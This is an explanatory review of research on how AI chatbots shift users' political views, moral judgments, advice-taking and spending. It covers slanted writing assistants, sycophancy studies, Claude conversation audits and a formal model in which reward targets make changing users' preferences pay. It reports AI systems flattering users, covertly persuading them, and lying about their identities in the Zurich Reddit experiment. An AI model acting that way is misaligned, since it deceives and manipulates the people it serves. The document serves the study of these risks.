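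A fading effect is just as hard to interpret. A voter may drift back towards her old view because she has forgotten a sound argument, or because she has since heard a better one. An effect also doesn't have to last long to matter. If a chatbot changes her mind the evening before an election, she will vote before the effect wears off.

It is also hard to tell whether a lasting change in moral judgment is an improvement. Two weeks after talking to a chatbot, someone might still be more lenient towards a manager who promotes a relative. A fact-checker can examine what the chatbot said about the case, but no record of events can settle whether the more lenient judgment is better.

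### How persistence compares across subjects

The proportion of an effect that lasts varies widely between studies, but the studies differ in their models, participants and methods as well as their topics. The follow-ups in the moral studies came after only two weeks, so they may have missed fading that would have appeared after a month. Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted longer than changes in political attitudes, perhaps because people hear about politics constantly but may rarely meet anyone who defends a theory about the moon landing that they have given up. None of the studies tested this explanation.

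The table includes only cases where a later answer can be compared with an immediate effect on the same measure. The figures for conspiracy beliefs come from the 2024 article before its correction. Those for candidates and votes come from the American election experiment and compare the randomly assigned groups.

| What changed | Study | Time until follow-up | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
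| Belief in the conspiracy theory discussed | Costello and colleagues | 2 months | About 100% (about 75% if everyone who dropped out reverted) |
| Belief in other conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues | 2 months | About 90% |
| Attitudes to British policies | Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Preference between Harris and Trump | Lin and colleagues | Over 1 month | About 25%, not statistically significant |
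| Intention to vote for Harris | Lin and colleagues | Over 1 month | Nearly all |
| Intention to vote for Trump | Lin and colleagues | Over 1 month | None |
| Rule-based moral inclination | Lyu and colleagues | 2 weeks | About 58% |
| Outcome-based moral inclination | Lyu and colleagues | 2 weeks | About 82% |

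## Influence from assistants that were not told to persuade

Almost all the chatbots in the experiments on politics and conspiracy theories had instructions to change someone's mind. People usually open a chatbot for another reason, such as drafting a letter, choosing a purchase or talking over a quarrel. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to help her write to the council about a proposed rent cap. If the assistant tends to produce sentences against rent caps, she may end up with a letter that opposes the cap more firmly than she did, and she may come to agree with it, even though nobody set out to persuade her. Of the situations researchers have tested, this is the closest to everyday use.

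Some researchers secretly instruct a model to favour one side. Their experiments show how a slanted model can affect users, but the researchers decide how strong the slant is. Others use a model as released and test whether users move towards the positions it already favours. Those studies are better evidence about real products, though a developer can change a model's slant with the next update.

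### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to show this kind of influence on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences, on a page resembling the discussion site Reddit, about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant powered by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the model give one group reasons why social media is good for society and the other group reasons why it is bad.

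People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some people probably accepted suggestions to save time, since the slant was strongest in the posts of those who finished quickly. But the slant was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes writing. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions.

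In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The positive assistant shifted opinions by d = 0.22 and the critical one by d = 0.19. Both effects were small, less than half the effect on the posts (about 0.5), so much of the slant in people's writing did not carry over into their survey answers.

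Few people noticed the slant. About its suggestions, 10% of those who shared the assistant's view and 30% of those who disagreed with it said they were unbalanced. These groups are approximate, because Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier views only after the task, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too. Krügel and colleagues found a similar shift when people said what they would have thought without ChatGPT's advice.

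### How a suggested sentence could change the writer's mind

Suppose the tenant pauses after typing "A rent cap would", and the assistant offers "discourage landlords from making repairs". She interrupts her own train of thought to consider the suggestion. It sounds plausible and saves her effort, so she accepts it, and her letter now contains an argument against the cap. If a neighbour later asks what she thinks and she has no settled opinion, she may infer one from what she wrote. Psychologists use the term self-perception for the way people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour.

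A participant may also just have learned a new argument. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the posts were slanted from the first sentence and did not become more slanted as people read more suggestions. However, the assistant was supplying text from the start, so the early slant may show only that people accepted that text. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that the assistant had more influence on people who accepted many suggestions. But people who already agreed with the assistant were more likely to accept its suggestions.

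A later experiment provides better evidence that writing matters. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published it in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* reports that it had 2,582 participants. They wrote about issues such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, whatever their own politics. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, biased suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. If people had only been learning new arguments, reading them should have changed their attitudes about as much.

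### Whether a warning helps

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither step reduced the change in attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that this surprised the team because both methods can protect people against misinformation.

A warning did help people whose chatbot had been instructed to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short notice that developers and others can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that a chatbot may present only one side. Without the notice, political attitudes moved by 8.4 points on average, and the notice cut this by about half. Also telling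 people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. Some of the 8.4 points was probably regression to the mean, because the chatbot argued against most people's first answers. A warning can't prevent regression to the mean, so the notice may have prevented more than half of the actual persuasion.

Warnings may work better in conversation because the user can recognize an argument and look for its weak points. The tenant, by contrast, is trying to finish a letter, and once she accepts a suggested sentence, it becomes part of her own argument. But the experiments also differed in their topics, models and warnings, so researchers would need to test this explanation directly, for example by giving the same warning to people who read an argument in a chat and people who see it as a suggested sentence.

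### The political lean a model already has

During the 2024 American presidential race, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that LLMs leaned strongly to the left and favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Voters then talked with models that had not been instructed to change anyone's vote. Biden supporters and neutral voters tended to move further towards Biden when the model's replies were more favourable to him. Trump supporters tended to become less supportive of Trump after replies that favoured Biden only subtly. These are correlations, and voters' own questions help determine the replies, so someone already warming to Biden may ask about his achievements and get a favourable answer. The results are now mainly of historical interest because Biden later left the race and developers have replaced those models.

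*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about default behaviour, because the researchers randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. These voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured in that model beforehand. The effect was at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising. People who knew LLMs well, followed the news or took an interest in politics were no less affected.

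Aldahoul and colleagues also compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Most earlier tests had found little political bias overall, but they found that strong positions on particular topics were cancelling each other out. For example, a model might be far to the left on immigration and equally far to the right on policing. Its average position would be moderate, but a user who asked only about immigration would see only its left-wing positions. Testing a model's overall politics could therefore miss much of its influence on individual users.

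Deliberately biased assistants can also influence how people choose between priorities. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them about any bias. Participants talked freely with the model while forming opinions on political topics and dividing up a budget, and the biased models influenced their decisions.

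In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants decided how to change American defence spending with help from either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The framing changed people's budgets, although some of those whose values conflicted with it held their original preference more strongly. A chatbot can therefore influence a decision by emphasising certain values, without giving false information or openly taking a side. The result doesn't show that people's values changed, since they may have applied the emphasised values only to this budget.

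### Agreement that hardens a judgment

Assistants can also be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 widely used models, partly on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The votes are an imperfect standard because they reflect the norms of one mostly American website, but the models' errors all favoured the person asking.

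Cheng and colleagues then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own past with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The researchers had deliberately made the sycophantic chatbot that way, but had checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on scales from 1 to 7.

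| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, putting things right or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew much more about them than the chatbot did. But the results for people's own conflicts are more relevant to ordinary use, and even a half-point drop could stop some people from apologising.

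Both experiments compared sycophantic AI with franker AI rather than with no AI, so some of the difference may have arisen because the franker AI made people doubt themselves. The results don't show what people would have thought if they had worked through the conflict alone.

Flattery can make someone more certain of a judgment without changing which side they are on. Suppose two brothers have fallen out over who should look after their mother, and each rates his own conduct 5 out of 7. After telling his side to a sycophantic chatbot, each raises his rating to 6. A count of people who changed sides would show no effect, and the average opinion about which brother was right would stay the same because the two moved in opposite directions. But each is now less likely to ring the other. Most experiments on moral advice and political persuasion would miss this effect because they measure movement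 towards a position the researchers chose.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their perspective, so it may harden judgments partly through omission. Each brother's chatbot could do this without saying anything false if it never asked how the other brother was coping.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The Transmitter reports that participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users may enjoy flattery without recognising it, which is a problem if developers use ratings like these to train their models.

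### Following advice and benefiting from it

None of these experiments tracked people in their daily lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a study by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem in their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked with it about their hobbies.

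Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had.

These figures do not show how much the chatbot changed people's behaviour. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, because it had made suggestions to them too. A man who asked about his bad back and was told to walk more might have been planning to do that anyway. To measure the advice's influence, researchers would need to know how many people with similar problems took the same steps without it. People also reported their own behaviour, and they may have wanted to seem cooperative.

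The trial randomly assigned whether GPT-4o had details about the person and their problem, so it does show the effect of personalisation. With those details, 77.7% of people said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them. The researchers suspect that the effect could be larger in products that remember hundreds of conversations. People were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them more. But the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis and had not varied the flattery, so the link may reflect the kind of person who attracts or seeks flattery.

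The advice did not make people feel better. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, and by the follow-up the two groups were about the same. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was just as true in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. An assistant's influence on what people do is therefore poor evidence that it has helped them.

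### Help with money

Experiments with real money at stake can measure what people do as well as what they report. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* describes a field experiment with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, that could appeal their property tax bills. All had access to a website with instructions and evidence for an appeal, and a random half also got a chatbot to answer questions. Of the households with the chatbot, 78% started a conversation with it, and access made households more likely to file an appeal without hiring a human agent. The chatbot probably made it easier for people to act on an existing wish for a lower tax bill rather than creating that wish.

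It is unclear whether chatbots help shoppers get what they want. Zac and Gal randomly assigned people to make real purchases with either a traditional search tool or a conversational AI. Those using AI spent more, and with a customised version the increase averaged more than one euro on a small budget. They report in ProMarket that the products had no better user ratings. The shoppers trusted the AI less than the search tool and found the task harder, so trust doesn't explain the extra spending. Zac and Gal attribute it to the AI changing which products people saw. Some shoppers may therefore have missed cheaper products they would have been happy with.

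A model's default financial advice can also steer people towards particular choices, though not necessarily harmful ones. *AI Financial Advice* collected requests for help with spending and investing from a representative sample of people, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen if people followed its answers. They would save more for emergencies, invest in a wider range of shares and hold fewer shares as they aged, which is broadly consistent with economic theory. The advice also differed between men and women. About two-thirds of the difference in how much they were advised to hold in shares arose because men and women wrote different requests, and the rest came from how the model responded to the person's gender. The simulation doesn't show how many people would follow the advice.

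People often follow a chatbot's advice when it promotes a particular product. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered participants two virtual funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Because that chatbot was deliberately selling, the result suggests how much a strongly biased assistant could influence choices, not how much ordinary assistants do.

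### What records of real conversations show

Company records cover ordinary use on a larger scale than any experiment can. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

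Sharma and colleagues illustrate the differences between distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by telling her that the land is only scrub. It could distort her value judgment by pressing her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above a forest she cares about. It could distort her action by drafting a public comment that fails to express her view. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean basic values, not preferences about a single case.

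A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for value judgments to be distorted. A conversation had this potential if the user handed moral judgments over to the AI. They rated the potential as moderate if the user regularly relied on the AI to decide what was right, for instance by asking whether they were a good person, and as severe if the user systematically gave up their own moral judgment, for instance by saying that they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance.

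Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was a severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. But chatbots have so many users that even these rates imply many cases. If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

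About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some relationship conversations, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophantic replies.

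The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. They found evidence that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. They found signs of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations, but no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment.

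Such cases may still have occurred. Someone whose values have shifted may not notice, and someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot. The definition also misses influence on people who never asked for a moral judgment. If the tenant's letter turned her against the rent cap, the transcript would show only a request for help with writing. But some of the conversations that did count may have been harmless. A man who asks Claude whether he was wrong to miss a funeral might consider its answer and then make up his own mind.

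Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, which adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that standard would count a rating of "severe" as a match when a human had chosen "moderate". Small errors matter a lot when severe cases are so rare. If only one conversation in 2,000 were truly severe and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, about two-thirds of the cases it reported would be false.

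To learn whether assistants change people's values over time, researchers would need more than better classification. They would have to ask users about their values before they started using an assistant and again weeks or months later, and compare any changes with those in similar people who had not used one.

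## What happens in ordinary use, outside the survey

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the longest field experiment so far, in which 3,160 participants used a chatbot for eight weeks and brought up whatever subjects they liked. The study randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally, and without revealing its aim. If the policy were a higher minimum wage, for example, a café owner who supported it might ask for help with a staff budget and get a remark about lost jobs along with the figures. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

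Eight weeks of stealthy persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The share of supporters changed by 1 percentage point after the stealthy persuasion and by 21 points after the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

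The smaller figure is hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance could move the estimate by about 0.05 in either direction, even after adjusting for people's first answers. In that case, the true effect of the stealthy chatbot could be zero or more than twice the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

Timing may explain part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had probably faded little when Kalla measured attitudes, whereas a remark from the second week had had six weeks to fade. In an earlier experiment on immigration with 5,198 people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that 57% of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025). Fading at that rate could explain a twofold difference, but not a tenfold one.

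### Weak arguments or few chances to make them

The average shift across the whole group doesn't show whether the stealthy chatbot argued often and persuaded hardly anyone, or rarely had the chance to argue. If everyone in the group raised the policy, they moved by 0.034 on average. If only one in ten raised it, the same group average would mean that those people moved by an average of 0.34, almost as far as people who had the open conversation.

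If the policy rarely came up, the chatbot might have much more influence on subjects that people discuss with it every day. The fairest test would include only people who raised the policy, and compare those who used the stealthy chatbot with those who used the unmodified one. Both chatbots behave alike until the policy comes up, so random assignment should keep the two groups similar.

Other experiments suggest that a lack of opportunity to influence people explains a good part of the result. Jakesch and colleagues also hid the slant of the writing assistants they tested, but all their participants were writing about the topic in question, and opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations.

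A milder political lean may have no effect even when the topic is certain to come up. The 3.5-point shift that Aldahoul and colleagues found among voters is an average over models instructed to argue for a side and models that simply answered. The models instructed to argue had a large effect. Those that simply answered had no measurable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a model's default politics don't influence its users' politics in a single conversation.

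### Getting voters to talk to a chatbot

Researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot, but campaigns mostly can't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. This objection would stand even if every change of mind in the laboratory were sincere and led to action. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots get people to sign real petitions, but those people had already agreed to take part in the study.

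Chen and colleagues measured how many people would have such a conversation in their own time. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages, fewer than 1 in 100. They estimated that showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, assuming each conversation worked as well as those in their surveys.

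Chen and colleagues also estimated that a campaign would spend between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 for online video advertisements. Simon cites these figures as evidence that chatbots are cheap, but they depend heavily on the assumption that a chatbot would work as well in a campaign as in a survey, while an advertisement would work only 1% as well. They had asked 12 experts about advertisements, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the estimate for chatbots.

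Campaigns that used AI to text voters in 2026 met the same obstacle. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives figures from Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that sells the service. About 5–10% of people reply, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That means somewhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 recipients has a conversation of any length, and a seller has no reason to understate the number. One campaign had a reply rate of only 1.7%, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

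Some candidates still think it is worthwhile to text voters with chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who is "personally pretty against AI" but uses chatbots so that more voters feel heard. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations in a day, so even if few voters reply, it may reach more people than a few volunteers could.

### What the 2026 midterms can show

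Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, the effect would appear in election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 American midterms, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had changed minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

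This is weak evidence. The experiments with large effects tested conversations, not advertisements that AI helped to make. Anyone the advertisements persuaded in September would have told pollsters so in October, so only a late change would show up as a polling error. Polls are also wrong for many other reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote. It would be just as bad an inference to cite the same four points as proof that the left-wing lean of popular chatbots had moved voters at the last minute.

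The effects would also be too small to see in an election result. Aldahoul and colleagues cite an estimate that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. If 1% of voters had a proper conversation with a campaign's chatbot by text message, and 5% of those changed their vote, the result would shift by 0.05 points. An election therefore can't show whether a chatbot is persuasive when so few people talk to it.

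Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda is more direct because it concerns audiences rather than election results. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far the material spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed because they lacked readers, which supports Simon's point about attention but doesn't show what would have happened if people had read the posts.

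In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) guesses that present AI is somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently modest effects in the world than to the experiments. That is reasonable for persuasion as Linch defines it, which includes attracting attention and building relationships, but those effects are weaker evidence of how well an AI can persuade someone who is already listening. Much of the dispute over laboratory results arises because people have different abilities in mind when they talk about persuasion.

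Linch also describes an experiment outside a survey, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Its accounts apparently changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. They also lied freely, posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, among others. The readers were unpaid and didn't know they were in an experiment, but unlike most voters, they had come looking for counterarguments.

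### An assistant that already has its user's attention

People start conversations with AI assistants themselves, so the obstacle Simon describes is much lower for the companies that make assistants than for a campaign, or anyone else, that has to approach strangers. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and that millions turn to them for election information.

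However, having someone's attention doesn't guarantee influence over them. Kalla's participants had their chatbot for eight weeks, and their views barely changed. Chen and colleagues predicted in 2025 that chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users came to trust them. This is still a conjecture, and the first eight-week test gives it little support.

Some evidence suggests that people resist persuasion less when they know it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. In Chen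 and colleagues' immigration experiment, by contrast, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. Perhaps people defend their political views against anyone, and resist AI less mainly on matters they care less about.

A better reply to the sceptics is that people bring their own questions to an assistant, which gives it chances to influence them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that political campaigns are learning to influence what voters' chatbots say about them. Jordan Haines, who works for a group that encourages liberal-leaning people to run for office, thinks candidates have "an immense amount of control" over this. That may be optimistic, since Haines's team built a system for the purpose. Even if candidates can control a chatbot's answer, it may not influence the voter who reads it.

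Company records show that people ask Claude about their relationships and their own conduct. There is less evidence about how such advice affects them, and most of it concerns practical matters. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) found in *What Would Jeeves Do?* that a conversation of up to five minutes about inflation and household budgets changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending, while their understanding of inflation stayed much the same. Advice can apparently change what people do without teaching them much, but we can only guess whether it works the same way when a daughter asks if she owes her father another visit.

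The remaining reply is that small shifts can matter at scale. If a referendum would otherwise pass by 50.4% to 49.6%, one voter in a hundred switching from yes to no would defeat it. To have this effect, an assistant would have to move most of its users in the same direction. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects across a divided population would tend to cancel out. Popular assistants may well lean the same way, but Aldahoul and colleagues found no measurable effect when models answered in their usual way. A developer or government could deliberately slant a popular assistant, though nobody has shown that this has happened. A reasonable first guess is that such a slant would shift opinion on a policy by about 1 point.

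### Warning people before they talk

If openly persuasive conversations are the main danger, a warning may be a simple defence. The short notice that Orchinik and Rand tested in September 2026 reduced attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. The average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because attitudes on some topics had moved little without the notice. The notice didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, so they seem to have become warier of political persuasion but not of chatbots in general.

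*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) supports the idea that people need to know a chatbot's purpose. In its experiment on 60 British policy questions, a plain label had almost no effect, but showing people the chatbot's actual instructions before they started reduced persuasion by roughly 6 to 8 points. This effect was stronger than the one Costello and colleagues found when they warned believers in conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently when a chatbot is correcting a factual belief than when it is arguing about politics.

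Neither finding applies easily to daily use. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes right after the conversation, so they have shown only that the protection lasts for minutes. Someone who reads the notice in January may have forgotten it by March, when she asks for help with her household bills and the chatbot adds a remark about taxes. If the notice appears every time, she may stop reading it. Whoever runs a stealthy chatbot also has no reason to show her its instructions.

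### What one policy over eight weeks leaves open

Kalla's experiment dealt with an economic policy, so its result is not a reliable estimate for moral questions. People also hear about economic policy from parties, newspapers and colleagues, which may counter what a chatbot says. A man deciding whether to lend his brother money for the third time may consult only a chatbot. He is asking because he is unsure, and in the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, people who were unsure of a moral judgment were more likely to reverse it.

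He has also asked for a verdict. Kalla's chatbot couldn't make its case until the topic came up, and then it had to argue against a view the person already held. When someone asks for advice, the topic is certain to come up, and the person may have no settled view to defend. Both differences would probably make an assistant more influential, though the field experiment didn't test requests for advice.

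An eight-week experiment also can't show what several years of use would do. If each eight-week period added 0.034 standard deviations, as in Kalla's experiment, and none of the change faded, the total after a year would be about 0.22, more than half the effect of the open conversation. If the change instead faded at the rate that Chen and colleagues measured for immigration, about 41% of it would survive each eight-week period, and the total would level off at roughly 0.06 however long the person used the assistant. No experiment has run long enough to show which estimate is closer.

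## Why a target made of preferences fails when the assistant can change them

An assistant judged by how well it satisfies its user's preferences can raise its score by changing those preferences. Any change is therefore a problem for a target defined by preferences, although nobody yet knows how much years of using an assistant would change what people want.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her give away £500. She values a gift to a local charity at 6 out of 10 and a gift to a global one at 4. The table shows three policies the assistant could follow. The score is the value she ends up placing on the charity that gets the money.

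| Policy | Value of local charity at the end | Value of global charity at the end | Charity funded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaves her values alone | 6 | 4 | Local | 6 |
| B: talks her into preferring the global charity | 3 | 9 | Global | 9 |
| C: talks her into a stronger preference for the local charity | 9 | 3 | Local | 9 |

B and C both score 3 points higher than A, although they push the donor in opposite directions, so the target rewards changing her in either direction. A and C send the same money to the same charity, so C's extra 3 points come entirely from the change in her.

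C may leave her better off, because she now cares more about the charity she supports. But B would have made her just as enthusiastic about the other charity, and the score is no basis for preferring either result. It also doesn't reflect even a large difference in how many lives £500 would save at each charity.

### The formal model

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that learns from rewards. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function awards the system points. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total.

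Their version lets the reward function change with the person. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as which charity has the money.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, written θ, covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The donor has three, one for each pair of values in the table.
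- A is the set of actions, such as making an argument or arranging a gift.
- T gives the probability of each next state and each next θ, depending on the current ones and the action.
- Rθ is the reward function that applies when the person is in cognitive state θ.

Because the action affects the next θ, the assistant can also earn points by persuading the donor. The developer still has to decide which θ to use for scoring. The donor's table uses what Carroll and colleagues call final reward, in which every step is scored using the person's last cognitive state. In real-time reward, each step is scored using the person's cognitive state at that step.

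In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. Real-time reward scores each showing by the preferences Bob has just before it, so the running total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to convert him. Under final reward, converting him is the best policy even over a single step, because every showing is scored by the preferences he ends up with.

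Real-time reward would also favour changing the donor if she gave every year. Suppose persuading her takes up the first year, and she gives nothing until the second. Policy A earns 6 points every year, while policy C earns 0 in the first year and 9 in each later one. The two are level at 18 points after three years, and C leads from the fourth year on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the original one. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy under real-time reward makes the change, provided the period is long enough.

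Under one definition, a target creates an incentive to influence when every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The donor's case meets this definition because B and C are the only optimal policies and both change her preferences.

Influence can meet this definition without being bad. Bob's numbers could equally describe a man who hates running until he takes it up. Carroll and colleagues point out that some systems, such as teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, exist to influence people, and that mathematics alone may not identify which of a person's possible selves should judge the influence.

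They also compare their targets with how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a model's replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

### Recommender systems that change their users

This worry predates today's chatbots. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a news site whose algorithm is rewarded for predicting what readers will click. The algorithm can improve its score by predicting better or by making readers more predictable. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a change can be good, as when a collision alarm makes crashes rarer.

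Experiments showed that an incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns, until someone changes the training method. In one test, a program repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it points in the current round but earned it more in the next. The researchers wanted the program to maximise only its current points, so it should never have cooperated. Simple learning methods passed tests of this kind. Failures became common when the researchers trained several copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection compared results over many rounds, so it could favour programs that sacrificed points early on.

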